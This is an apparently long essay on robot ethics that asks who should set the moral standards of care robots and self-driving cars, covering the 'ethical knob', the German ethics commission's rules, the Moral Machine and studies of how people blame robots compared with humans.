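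No theory does best on all five tests, and the right choice depends on what the robot does. For a care robot, the Andersons' approach looks best, combined with a few absolute prohibitions, such as never using force to give a drug. The doctor can check the scores, the patient can hear the rule before she agrees to it, and most mistakes lead only to an unnecessary phone call. Prediction of the kind A used is worth adding for sudden physical dangers, such as a fall that the robot can foresee but has no time to ask about. The case for Leben's rule is weaker because the rule depends heavily on the one number that a car is likely to get wrong. Virtue ethics is more useful to the people who draw up the robot's options, who can learn from watching good nurses.

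## Who should set a robot's moral standards?

Before a robot can use any ethical theory, someone has to settle details the theory leaves open, such as how bad a missed pill is, which actions are forbidden or which nurse is worth copying. These decisions could fall to the robot's maker, its owner or user, the profession it works in, the people its actions affect, or the state. Most of the debate has been about care robots and self-driving cars. One important difference between them is that a car can kill someone who never agreed to ride in it.

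### The maker

The case for letting the maker decide is that it writes the software, so it has to choose some standards anyway, and it knows better than anyone what the machine can detect. In *Autonomes Fahren*, a handbook on self-driving, the philosopher Patrick Lin gives companies a self-interested reason to take ethics seriously. If a company ignores ethics and its car behaves badly, a court could find that it designed the car negligently.

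But makers also have customers to please. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) point out in *The Ethical Knob* that passengers buy or rent the car, so competition would push makers to protect them at the expense of pedestrians. In 2016 a Mercedes representative seemed to confirm this by saying that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Daimler, the parent company, told Autohub that this misrepresented its position. It said it had made no decision in favour of occupants and would do what the law and social acceptance allowed. That reply is sensible, but in effect it leaves somebody else to set the standard.

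Fear of being sued can distort a maker's judgement as much as the desire for sales can. Millar (2016), in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, imagines Mia, an alcoholic who has broken her pelvis and rents a care robot so she can leave hospital early. Within a week the robot refuses to bring her any more alcohol. Its maker probably set this limit to avoid being sued for dispensing a harmful substance rather than to help Mia, though the limit may still be good for her.

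The maker is also in a weak legal position. A driver who hits a pedestrian because he would have died by swerving can often plead necessity, but a programmer is in no danger when she writes the car's instructions. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would let her decide in advance that a car should kill several pedestrians to save its one passenger.

### The user and her proxy

Millar, a philosopher and engineer, argues that a device that decides for its user acts as her moral proxy, like a person who makes medical decisions on a patient's behalf. Until well into the twentieth century, doctors commonly made such decisions for their patients, including how the patients would die. The medical profession has since rejected this as paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for her own good. Millar sees no reason to accept the same paternalism from designers.

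His best example is Jane, who has an implanted defibrillator, a tiny robot that detects a dangerous heart rhythm and shocks the heart back to normal. It has saved her life twice. Now she is dying of cancer and wants it switched off, because patients compare the shock to a horse's kick in the chest and she doesn't want that to be the last thing she feels. Her medical team has agreed not to resuscitate her. But the doctor in charge of the device refuses to deactivate it, saying this would be a form of assisted suicide, so it will keep performing a treatment that she has refused from everyone else.

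Millar is right about Jane, but his argument is much weaker for cars. In another of his cases, Sarah's car is approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Sarah. Millar treats this partly as an end-of-life decision that belongs to Sarah, since she might prefer to die herself. But no hospital lets a patient's proxy decide that a stranger should die in the patient's place. The comparison with medicine supports letting Sarah sacrifice herself, but not letting her sacrifice the child.

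Millar partly sees the difficulty, because he extends the idea of a user to "moral users", meaning everyone whose moral situation a device changes. These include Jane's partner, her doctor, the paramedics who may one day treat her and, presumably, the child in the road. The list is useful to a designer, but once it includes the child, the rule "follow the user's wishes" no longer determines what the car should do.

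### The profession

A care robot could instead follow the standards of nursing. Patients know roughly what to expect from a nurse, and a professional body can discipline one who falls short. Nursing also has a workable line between deciding for a patient and overruling her. Once a patient in intensive care has consented to a course of treatment, the nurse may choose among many drugs within the standard of care without asking again. If the treatment changes, the nurse or a colleague has to ask the patient for consent again. Similarly, a robot could time the reminders itself but would need the patient's consent before it started reporting to her daughter.

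However, professional standards have been wrong before, as the old paternalism was. Members of a profession also disagree. Jane's doctor is following a professional conscience that many other doctors don't share. Many robots, such as a vacuum cleaner with a camera or a robot that delivers groceries along the pavement, have no profession to copy.

Roboticists could write their own standards. In 2014, Laurel Riek and Don Howard proposed a code that would require a robot to treat people at least as respectfully as a human would, "to the extent feasible". Millar asks which human they have in mind, since an average person sometimes lets a door slam in somebody's face. He also worries that a company could use the word "feasible" to excuse whatever its product was designed to do. For example, a robot designed to flatter its owner's dates can't feasibly be honest with them.

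### An ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues, who are lawyers, suggest letting the passenger choose. Their imaginary car has a knob with three settings. The altruistic setting always sacrifices the passengers to save others, the egoistic setting always sacrifices others to save the passengers, and the impartial setting minimises deaths. The knob is an ethics setting, an adjustable parameter that determines whose interests a machine favours when they conflict. If the passengers are in no danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

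Real crashes involve probabilities, so the full version of the knob turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Its position *x* is the weight of a passenger's life, and 1 − *x* is the weight of an outsider's. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of death and picks the manoeuvre with the lower result. Suppose the knob is at 0.6, swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, and going straight on has a 90 percent chance of killing a pedestrian:

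- Swerve: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Straight on: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 percent, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would not swerve, although an impartial car still would.

The lawyers' main argument for the knob is that it returns the choice to someone whose own life is at stake, so the defence of necessity may apply again. A passenger could also change the setting when she has a child on board, and people might be more willing to buy a car that reflects their convictions.

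The legal argument has a gap because the lawyers themselves say that necessity requires a present danger, and there is none when the owner sets the knob in her garage. It is also unclear who should set the knob. A father who chooses the altruistic setting also chooses it for the children in the back seat. A driverless taxi belongs to a company, and its passengers change with each trip.

The worst problem is how selfish a setting the knob allows. At 0.99, the car gives its passenger's life a weight of 0.99 and a pedestrian's 0.01. It would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2 percent risk of death, since 0.01 × 1 is less than 0.99 × 0.02, even though swerving would give a 98 percent chance that nobody died. Contissa and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They expect insurers to charge selfish owners more, and they want each legal system to set a limit, so even the best-known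 proposal for letting users decide relies on the state to restrict their choice. A manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal setting would be liable along with the passenger.

### A game with two owners

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2016 that the state should go further and impose one setting on everyone. They think personal settings would leave even selfish people worse off. To illustrate this with a small game, suppose Ana and Ben each own a self-driving car and can make it either impartial or selfish. Each cell gives Ana's yearly risk of death per 100,000, then Ben's, using invented numbers.

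| | Ben's car is impartial | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car is impartial | 4 / 4 | 7 / 3 |
| Ana's car is selfish | 3 / 7 | 6 / 6 |

If Ben chooses an impartial setting for his car, Ana lowers her risk from 4 to 3 by choosing a selfish one for hers. If he chooses a selfish setting, she lowers her risk from 7 to 6 by doing the same. So a selfish setting is safer for her whatever he does, and Ben can reason in the same way. They both end up with a risk of 6 when they could have had 4, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to choose the impartial setting would not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

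Gogoll and Müller expect people who start with the impartial setting to notice that others are taking advantage of them, and to switch. They would therefore take the choice away by imposing a rule on manufacturers. Bracanović quotes the rule in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

The argument depends on several assumptions, and it fails if they are false.

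It assumes that owners care only, or almost only, about themselves. Suppose Ana gives Ben's risk a weight *w* compared with her own. If his car is impartial, her weighted risk is 3 + 7*w* with a selfish setting and 4 + 4*w* with an impartial one, so she prefers the impartial setting when *w* is above one third. The threshold is the same if his car is selfish, and it corresponds to a position of 0.75 on the lawyers' knob. If most owners would set the knob lower than that, there is no dilemma.

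It also assumes that a selfish setting costs its owner nothing. In this game, a selfish setting always lowers its owner's annual risk of death by one chance in 100,000. If she would pay ten million dollars to avoid certain death, that reduction is worth a hundred dollars a year to her, so a larger insurance surcharge on selfish settings would lead her to choose an impartial one without a mandate.

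The argument for impartial cars also assumes that everybody runs the same risks. In *Autonomous cars*, a seminar presentation, Pan (2022) summarises Gogoll and Müller's example of two cars, one carrying one person and the other carrying two. Impartial cars sacrifice the person travelling alone, so one person dies. If both cars are selfish and the occupants of either are equally likely to die, 1.5 people die on average. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the three should prefer the impartial rule, which cuts her risk from a half to a third. But for a woman who always commutes alone, the rule raises the risk from a half to certainty. It is not in her own interest, though she may still have a moral duty to accept it.

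Finally, a mandate may deter buyers. Contissa and colleagues fear that many people would refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them. If driving oneself carried a risk of 10 in the example above, everyone the mandate deterred would be worse off than if all robots were selfish.

Even where the argument works, it only justifies removing the selfish option, not stopping Ana from being more generous than the law requires. Paul Formosa argues in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* for combining state-mandated default settings with limited user control. That seems the best arrangement if cars have ethics settings at all.

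Bracanović thinks self-driving cars should have no ethics setting. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as means to the passenger's survival, and that a mandatory one does the same to whoever is in the smaller group. He compares the mandatory setting to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs, saving two or more patients each time. The lottery would save lives, but people would live in fear of it. The comparison is not very close, because the lottery kills people who were in no danger, while in many crashes everyone concerned is already in danger. The designers of a car without an ethics setting also make a choice. If the car always brakes in its lane, they have decided in favour of whoever is standing in the next one, though without comparing anyone's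 worth.

### What Germany decided

The state can bind every maker and owner, and in a democracy voters can replace the people who wrote the rules. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that European states have a legal duty to protect life. He concludes that they may not leave decisions about these dilemmas to companies or private individuals, who have no right to decide over life and death except in an emergency.

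Germany tried first, in 2016, when its transport minister appointed an ethics commission of 14 people under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The members included philosophers, lawyers and engineers, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the main motoring club and the consumers' federation. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, most of which concern ordinary safety, data and liability. Its main advice on crashes was to design cars and roads so that dilemmas don't arise. It held that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in an "ethically unquestionable" way. It also wanted an independent public agency to collect the lessons of real accidents.

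The German parliament passed an act on autonomous driving in 2021, and a decree followed in 2022. They adopted only some of the rules.

| The commission's rule | German law |
|---|---|
| Reduce harm as far as possible | Required |
| Put human life before animals and property | Required |
| Make no distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition | Required |
| Do not offset victims against one another | Not mentioned |
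| Programming that reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable" | Neither required nor forbidden |
| Those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved | A car must not put its occupants' lives before other people's |

The last provision is in the decree, and Kirchmair reports that people call it the "Mercedes rule" because it responds to the remark about protecting occupants first. In effect, Germany has ruled out the selfish settings on the knob. The rule's wording does not forbid a passenger from choosing an altruistic setting.

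The commission could not agree on whether the number of victims should count, so the law does not address it. Its members cited a Constitutional Court ruling on hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. They also recognised the merit of an argument much like Gogoll and Müller's, that if a program lowers everyone's risk equally before anyone knows who will be in the crash, it is in the interest even of the people it later sacrifices. The report rejects offsetting lives against one another, but allows that minimising the number of victims might be permissible when all of them are already in danger. It also notes that the experts disagreed.

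A manufacturer still has to program a car that could hit three people or turn and hit one. Most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids counting lives, but the act does not say so, and Kirchmair thinks European human rights law would allow it. The act's silence returns part of the decision to the manufacturer, which is what Kirchmair wanted to prevent. The practical effect has been small so far. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, complains in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the move from testing to regular operation has stalled in Germany while other countries advance faster.

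The main problem with letting the state set the standards is its power. The commission worried that a government would be acting paternalistically if it prescribed the correct choice in matters of life and death. A worse government could use the same clause of the act to rank its citizens, and that ranking would apply in every car in the country. The ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics is therefore the most valuable part of the German law, even though a car will rarely be able to detect characteristics such as a person's occupation.

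### Asking more people

The people a robot affects have a strong claim to set its moral standards, since they bear the consequences. Pedestrians, for example, don't choose the self-driving cars that pass them. But there are too many pedestrians to consult, and nobody knows in advance which of them will be hit.

The Open Roboethics initiative, a group of researchers based mainly at the University of British Columbia, began by polling the public online. One of its members, the engineer Mike Van der Loos, told Motherboard that ethics is "an emergent property of a society" and that one has to study it to understand it. The polls turned up considerations that engineers might miss. When the group asked about robots that help people bathe, some respondents feared losing control to a machine, while others were glad that no human would see them naked. A designer who knows this can add a stop button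 and leave out the camera.

The polls are a weak way to settle anything. Motherboard noted that some had too few participants, and people who answer questions online seldom need help bathing. Bracanović makes the more basic objection that a majority can be wrong, as everyone accepts in debates about capital punishment. In one of the group's polls, 77 percent of respondents said engineers lacked the moral authority to decide the tunnel case, but they split almost evenly between drivers and lawmakers when asked who had it.

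Other methods involve fewer people for longer. In value-sensitive design, the design team identifies the human values a product affects, such as privacy or trust, and turns them into technical requirements. In 2017 Hee Rin Lee, Selma Šabanović and colleagues described workshops with older adults who had depression, in which the participants learned about robots and the researchers learned about the participants' lives. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed putting an ethicist on the design team. Millar thinks there are too few ethicists for that. He would have them train engineers to handle common problems and ask for help with hard ones, such as deciding who may switch off an implant. He drafted a 12-part worksheet for this and filled it in for Mia's robot. Designers must describe the situation from her perspective, set out several possible designs that leave her different amounts of control,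 and give reasons for the one they accept.

These methods produce better robots, but the company still chooses whom to invite and what to do with their answers. Participation gives people power only if they can refuse something. For example, a residents' council that could send a care home's robot back to the manufacturer would have more say than a thousand poll respondents.

### Are the theories Western?

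Engineers have most often programmed the ideas of Bentham, Kant, Ross and Rawls, who all wrote in Europe or North America. Critics say that robot ethicists treat the concerns of one part of the world as universal. Some have made specific proposals based on other traditions.

The philosopher JeeLoo Liu published three Confucian rules for robots in 2017. A robot must above all fulfil the role people have assigned to it. When it has other options, it must not do what others would most dislike. As far as those two rules allow, it must also help people become better and refuse to help with projects that bring out the worst in them. Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and colleagues argued in 2020, also on Confucian grounds, that a robot should openly rebuke someone who asks it to do wrong, even if that is impolite. They reasoned that people become good partly through criticism from those around them. Most Western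 designers would think such a robot insufferable, but it would at least be honest with Mia about her drinking, which is more respectful than citing a safety limit.

In a 2020 Buddhist account of the ethics of robots and AI, the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom holds that a machine is excellent only if it combines technical skill with compassion, which includes working to relieve the suffering of all sentient beings. He calls this ideal "machine enlightenment". It would give little support to the selfish end of the knob, since Buddhists regard attachment to the self as a source of suffering. It also fits badly with the German rule that groups animals with property. A Buddhist could agree that the car should hit the dog rather than the child, but still want it to treat the dog as more than a damaged object.

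Ubuntu is a southern African tradition often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In 2021, Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher working in South Africa, drew on it and related African ideas to argue that machines should not maximise overall welfare. His reasons include human dignity and people's special duties to their families, which a machine that counts everybody equally would not account for. Sabelo Mhlambi used Ubuntu more politically in 2020, tracing much of the harm done by automated systems to the view of people as isolated reasoners and to the exclusion of marginalised communities from design.

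These ideas would change what some robots do. In the case of the elderly woman who doesn't want her daughter to know that she has refused her medicine, a designer who begins with individual rights will probably treat the daughter as an outsider who needs permission to know. One who begins with family roles or Ubuntu may think that the daughter is already involved, and that the robot should try to bring the two together before keeping a secret from either.

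The proposals have familiar weaknesses too. Liu's first rule emphasizes the robot's role without settling who may assign it, and a robot acting as a nurse's aide would behave differently from one acting as a family servant. "Compassion" is no easier to program than "kindness". The proposals also risk stereotyping. A company that shipped a Confucian setting to Seoul and an individualist one to Toronto would be guessing its customers' values from where they live, and many old women in Seoul want their privacy. Metz himself says that the values he draws on will appeal to people from many traditions, which supports offering more ideas to designers everywhere rather than sorting robots by country.

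### Being right and being in charge

Even when cultures disagree about morality, one can believe that some moral standards are correct and still ask who may impose them on others, which is a question of political fairness. The dispute about who should decide therefore does not require moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on a culture's or a person's own standards, so that no standard is better than another.

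Being right about what a person ought to do does not give anyone the authority to make her do it. A doctor may be right that a patient ought to take her heart drug, for her own sake and her family's, but that does not entitle the doctor to force her to take it. In the same way, a manufacturer could have the best ethicists in the world and the correct theory of confidentiality, and still have no authority to apply it through a robot in someone's bedroom without asking her.

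Relativism would not even protect the people usually thought to benefit from it. If right and wrong depend only on what a culture accepts, and a company's culture accepts imposing its values on foreign customers, the relativist can't say the company is making a mistake. Someone who objects is relying on a principle of fairness that she thinks the company ought to accept too.

Who can fairly set a robot's standards depends on the decision. A person should have the most say over what mainly affects her, so Jane should decide about her defibrillator and the elderly woman about what her daughter hears. Nurses and doctors know better than the patient or the manufacturer which missed doses are dangerous, so the robot should get that information from them. When a robot puts outsiders at risk, as a self-driving car does, its owner has a stake in which standards it follows, and the outsiders have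 no contract through which to negotiate them. Lawmakers should set the limits in these cases, after hearing from pedestrians and cyclists as well as carmakers.

The maker will still have to decide whatever the others leave open, such as what the robot does if the nurse's phone is off at three in the morning. The maker should write those decisions down in plain language and show them to the patient before she signs anything.

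## What do people expect of robots, and should that decide?

Lawmakers who set limits for robots, and manufacturers who decide what the law leaves open, could ask the public what it wants. Psychologists have been asking since about 2015, mostly by having people read a short story about a robot or a human who faces a hard choice. Participants then say what the character should do, or how much blame it deserves for what it did.

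### One miner or four

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many*, made the first direct comparison of how people judge a robot and a human in the same moral dilemma, using two online experiments with 316 people in total. In the story, four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will soon crash into a wall, killing them all. A switch can send the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Some participants read that a repairman stood at the switch, and others that a repair robot did. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so.

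Later studies have weakened the first finding. In 2025 Malle's group reported 13 studies in the journal *Cognition*, with about 7,700 participants, and found that people hold humans and robots to broadly similar norms in such dilemmas. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave the mine train story to 1,002 American adults and got the same result. The share who thought it permissible to divert the train was 71.1 percent for both the repairman and the robot. Slightly more people said that the robot should divert it (79 percent against 73), but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. In stories where saving the group means using the victim as an instrument, however, more people still seem to want a robot to sacrifice the victim than want a human to.

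The finding about blame has held up better. Malle and Scheutz found it again in three studies in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*. People blamed a human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found similar judgements in Japan and the United States. The 2025 series narrowed the effect to inaction, for which people blame a human less than a robot. They may sympathise with a person who can't bring themselves to kill, but not with a robot, though Malle's group calls its evidence for this explanation mixed.

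The public may judge a robot more harshly than a person for failing to act. This matters to designers who, like Arkin and Bringsjord, make a robot do nothing when it is unsure.

### When the engineers are visible

Chen and Xie showed the story to two more groups, who read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. One group judged the robot and the other judged the engineers.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | Should divert it, or program the robot to |
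|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, engineers not mentioned | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the engineers lowered support for the sacrifice by roughly ten percentage points, regardless of how much participants knew about AI. Not every comparison in the table is statistically reliable, so the result needs to be replicated.

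Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may dislike the sacrifice itself less than having an engineer program it, which turns a tragic exception into a rule for every future case. Or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. When participants explained their answers, this second objection appeared in 12.4 percent of the comments about the programmed robot, compared with 7.6 percent when the story left out the engineers.

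A designer who wants to follow public opinion must therefore choose among what people expect of a human on the spot, of a machine on the spot, and of someone who programs a machine in advance. If robots are tools, the last seems right, because every robot has engineers. For the mine train, the choice makes no practical difference, since most people favour diverting it in all four versions. But a ten-point shift would reverse the majority on any question where opinion is more evenly divided.

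### Hospitals and battlefields

The pattern changes in dilemmas unlike the trolley problem. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 5,837 people. In the main story, set in 2051, a man called Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will almost certainly never wake. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on.

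In the first experiment, with 628 participants, people approved less of turning off life support when the doctor was a robot. They showed no such bias when the doctor kept the patient alive. Czech speakers showed the same bias, and it remained when the AI only recommended the decision. It disappeared when a conscious patient had asked to die. Doubts about the machine's competence and its ability to explain itself accounted for part of the bias.

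The effect is real but small. In the first experiment, the combination of doctor and decision explained about 2 percent of the variation in approval. None of Laakasuo and colleagues' hypotheses held up consistently, so they treat the whole series as exploratory. They know of no theory that predicts when people will judge a robot differently.

An earlier study by Laakasuo's group tested a case similar to that of the elderly woman and her pills. Participants approved equally of a human nurse who forced medicine on a patient and one who respected the patient's refusal, but they accepted a robot nurse only if it respected the refusal. A robot maker could rely on this result more safely than on most in the field, because patients' rights already require respecting a refusal.

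In stories about military decisions, people sometimes blame a robot less than a human. Malle's group wrote in 2019 about how people judged a human pilot or an AI drone ordered to launch a missile that might harm bystanders. People blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying, but blamed the drone equally for either. They also blamed the drone less than the pilot for refusing. If this holds outside the laboratory, people might forgive a weapon more easily than a soldier for holding fire.

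It is less clear whom people blame when a machine does kill someone. In one of the three experiments in *Hazardous machinery*, people blamed a military robot more for a civilian's death if it was more sophisticated. They blamed the humans responsible for the safe operation of robots about as much as those responsible for ordinary machines. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, however, found that people blamed soldiers who did the fighting themselves more than soldiers who left it to a robot. As the soldiers became less involved, people shifted blame to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. Bryson fears that companies will use robots to escape blame, but in this study people still blamed the company.

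Other researchers find hardly any difference in how people judge humans and machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, report that people blamed whoever broke a norm, human or machine, and that the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 Americans to judge a case in which "Jarvis", described as an employee, a company or a robot, spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Stuart and Kneer had expected people to be most lenient with the robot, but ratings of how wrong the action was barely differed between the three. The ratings depended instead on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution.

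*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that whether people blame machines more or less than humans depends on the comparison. For example, when a human and an automated driver share a car and both make a mistake, people blame the automated driver less, but another team found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation it tested. So there is no general rule that people are harder on robots, and a maker who needs to know how people will judge its product would have to test it in the setting where it will be used.

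### Forty million decisions

These studies compare averages, so they reveal little about whether people agree with one another. The largest attempt to find out was the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Visitors saw pictures of a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone, and chose between two outcomes. Each session had 13 such choices. They varied the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether the victims were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. When the team published the results in *Nature* in 2018, it had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

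Three preferences were strong nearly everywhere: to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. They had weaker preferences for sparing people who were crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, and women, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

The team sorted 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster contained countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consisted mostly of Latin America, together with France and some places under French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The preference for humans over pets was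 also weaker in the Southern cluster.

A car that acts on these preferences has to be programmed with their strength as well as their direction, because it needs a rule for how many old people count for as much as one child. The clusters disagree about that number, and neighbours probably do too, even where they agree on the direction.

### A car for other people

Individuals also hold conflicting views. In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Rahwan published six surveys of 1,928 Americans in *Science*. In one of them, 76 percent thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23 percent favoured sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

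However, the same people preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers, even though they hoped others would buy cars that minimised deaths. They were also reluctant to let the government require cars that would sacrifice their passengers to minimise deaths. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. This supports Contissa and colleagues' fear that a mandate would put buyers off.

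The respondents were guessing about a product none of them could buy, and people now ride in driverless taxis without knowing how the car would choose, so the numbers may exaggerate the resistance. But the conflict is familiar, since people who approve of a tax may still hope to avoid paying it. Anyone who wants to follow public opinion faces an awkward choice among the different answers the same person gives as a moral judge, a customer and a voter.

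### Why listen to the public

One of two different reasons to take such surveys seriously is that public judgement may be evidence of what is right. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if each member of a large group judges independently and is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is almost certainly right. With 1,001 people who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

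By the same arithmetic, if a shared prejudice makes each person right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is almost certainly wrong, and asking 40 million people instead of a thousand makes an error even more likely. Since nobody can measure how often people are right about morality without already knowing the answers, the theorem gives little support to either side.

The other reason is legitimacy, since people have a claim to be heard about machines that will act among them. Awad's team argued that ethicists' agreement on how cars should behave would be of little use if citizens rejected it. Scheutz and Malle want findings about ordinary expectations to inform the moral and legal requirements for robots that can take or save lives, so that people will accept what these robots do. Stuart and Kneer add that even if people are mistaken to blame machines, the habit could become widespread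 enough to matter morally and legally, and that designers need to know how people will react.

In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), however, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that where reasonable people disagree, crowdsourced answers give neither enough justification nor political legitimacy. Comparing a survey with an election helps explain the lack of legitimacy. Voters know that their choice will bind them, they hear the other side first, and the losers can try again. Visitors to the Moral Machine had none of that, and were often just passing the time. Researchers who turn such answers into a decision-making algorithm give them an authority that the visitors never meant to grant.

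### How the question shapes the answer

The Moral Machine website made visitors choose between victims. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that this forced people to express preferences they would not otherwise act on. When Bigman and Gray added an option to treat the two sides equally, most participants chose it, even where the forced choice had shown a clear preference between groups. A car with failed brakes must still go somewhere, but it could stay in its lane or choose at random, without considering anybody's age.

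More seriously, the website offered no way to object to the car making the choice. *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) describes nine earlier studies in which participants disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. Asking such people which victim a robot should choose assumes they accept that a robot should make the choice.

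Smaller changes to a study can also affect its results. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, researchers removed words about mental states from their stories and clarified the question about responsibility, and an asymmetry between good and bad outcomes reversed. Among Chen and Xie's participants, 89 said that someone should divert the train although it was impermissible, and 43 said the opposite, so about one in eight would have counted as a supporter or an opponent depending on which question they were asked.

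Appearance has a similar effect. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) found that people condemned a sacrifice less when a pleasant-looking robot made it than when a creepy one did. A manufacturer could get the public to judge its robot's ethics more favorably by making the robot look more pleasant, which is a good reason not to treat those judgments as evidence about the ethics.

Defenders of surveys can fairly answer that wording affects elections and juries too, and that researchers should ask in several ways and trust the results that don't depend on the wording. Some findings do hold up. Most people favour saving the larger group in the mine train story whether a human or a robot is at the switch, and *Humans, machines, and double standards* cites several studies in which people wanted human drivers and self-driving cars to make similar choices. A preference for saving rich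 people over poor ones has no comparable support.

### Whose prejudices?

Most visitors to the Moral Machine were young men who had been to college. They preferred to save the young, which is suspicious in a young sample, but Awad's team found that no group, including older visitors, leaned the other way. Other samples are narrower. One experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* used 194 undergraduates, aged 19 on average, who took part for course credit. Chen and Xie used quotas to make their sample roughly match the American population by sex, age and ethnicity, but it still doesn't represent people in other countries.

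Even a representative sample could be prejudiced. The preference for sparing people of high status was stronger in countries with greater economic inequality, which suggests that visitors' answers partly reflected how their societies already treat the poor. The German rules forbid cars to distinguish people by age, which conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the data.

Awad's team wanted regulators to know about these preferences, so that those who give children no special protection would be ready for the outrage when a car kills a child to save an adult. That is a sensible use of the data, and the team never proposed putting all the preferences into cars. Others might remove the discriminatory preferences and follow the rest. But someone would have to decide which preferences are discriminatory, using a standard that didn't come from the survey, and the majority would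 then decide only what that standard leaves open.

### What robots do all day

Cars constantly distribute risk among road users, as Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan pointed out in 2019 in reply to the objection that robots will hardly ever face a trolley problem. A car that keeps further from a lorry on its left moves closer to a cyclist on its right. The difference is tiny on any one trip, but over billions of kilometres it changes who dies. Their answer is right, and it means that surveys about cars should ask about lane position and speed, because people's intuitions about these might be quite different from their intuitions about a certain death.

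The reply doesn't help with robots at home. Arnold and Scheutz, two members of the team behind the 2015 study, make this point in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*. They describe a household robot that pats people on the shoulder and plays its maker's jingle when a child gives it a high five. The child loses a clapping game and shoves the robot, and her parent angrily pulls her away. The robot detects that she is upset, puts a game on its chest screen, and invites her to sit in its warm lap.

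Nobody is in danger, but the robot has come between a parent and a child and advertised its maker. A reader can't easily judge from a paragraph whether that is harmless, because any harm would build up over months. Arnold and Scheutz want researchers to study such relationships for longer and outside the laboratory. They also ask whether a robot is acting for the person in front of it, for the relatives or clinic that paid for it, or for the wider community, which a trolley problem can't reveal.

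Surveys are most useful to robot makers as warnings about what will surprise or offend people. Suppose a poll found that 70 percent of adults thought a care robot should tell a daughter when her mother refuses to take her medicine. The maker would learn that many families will expect a call, but the result wouldn't establish that the robot may call against the mother's wishes.

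## What should a robot do when theories or people disagree?

Even after studying the theories and surveys, a robot's designers can disagree about what it should do when a patient refuses her medicine. Philosophers call doubt about which moral principles are right "moral uncertainty", to distinguish it from doubt about facts, such as how dangerous a missed dose is. The robot will respond somehow, even if only by staying silent, so researchers have looked for ways to choose an action without settling the disagreement first.

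### Weighting theories by credence

In one method, the designers give each moral theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so that the credences add up to 1. They also score each action under each theory. For each action, the robot multiplies each theory's score by that theory's credence and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

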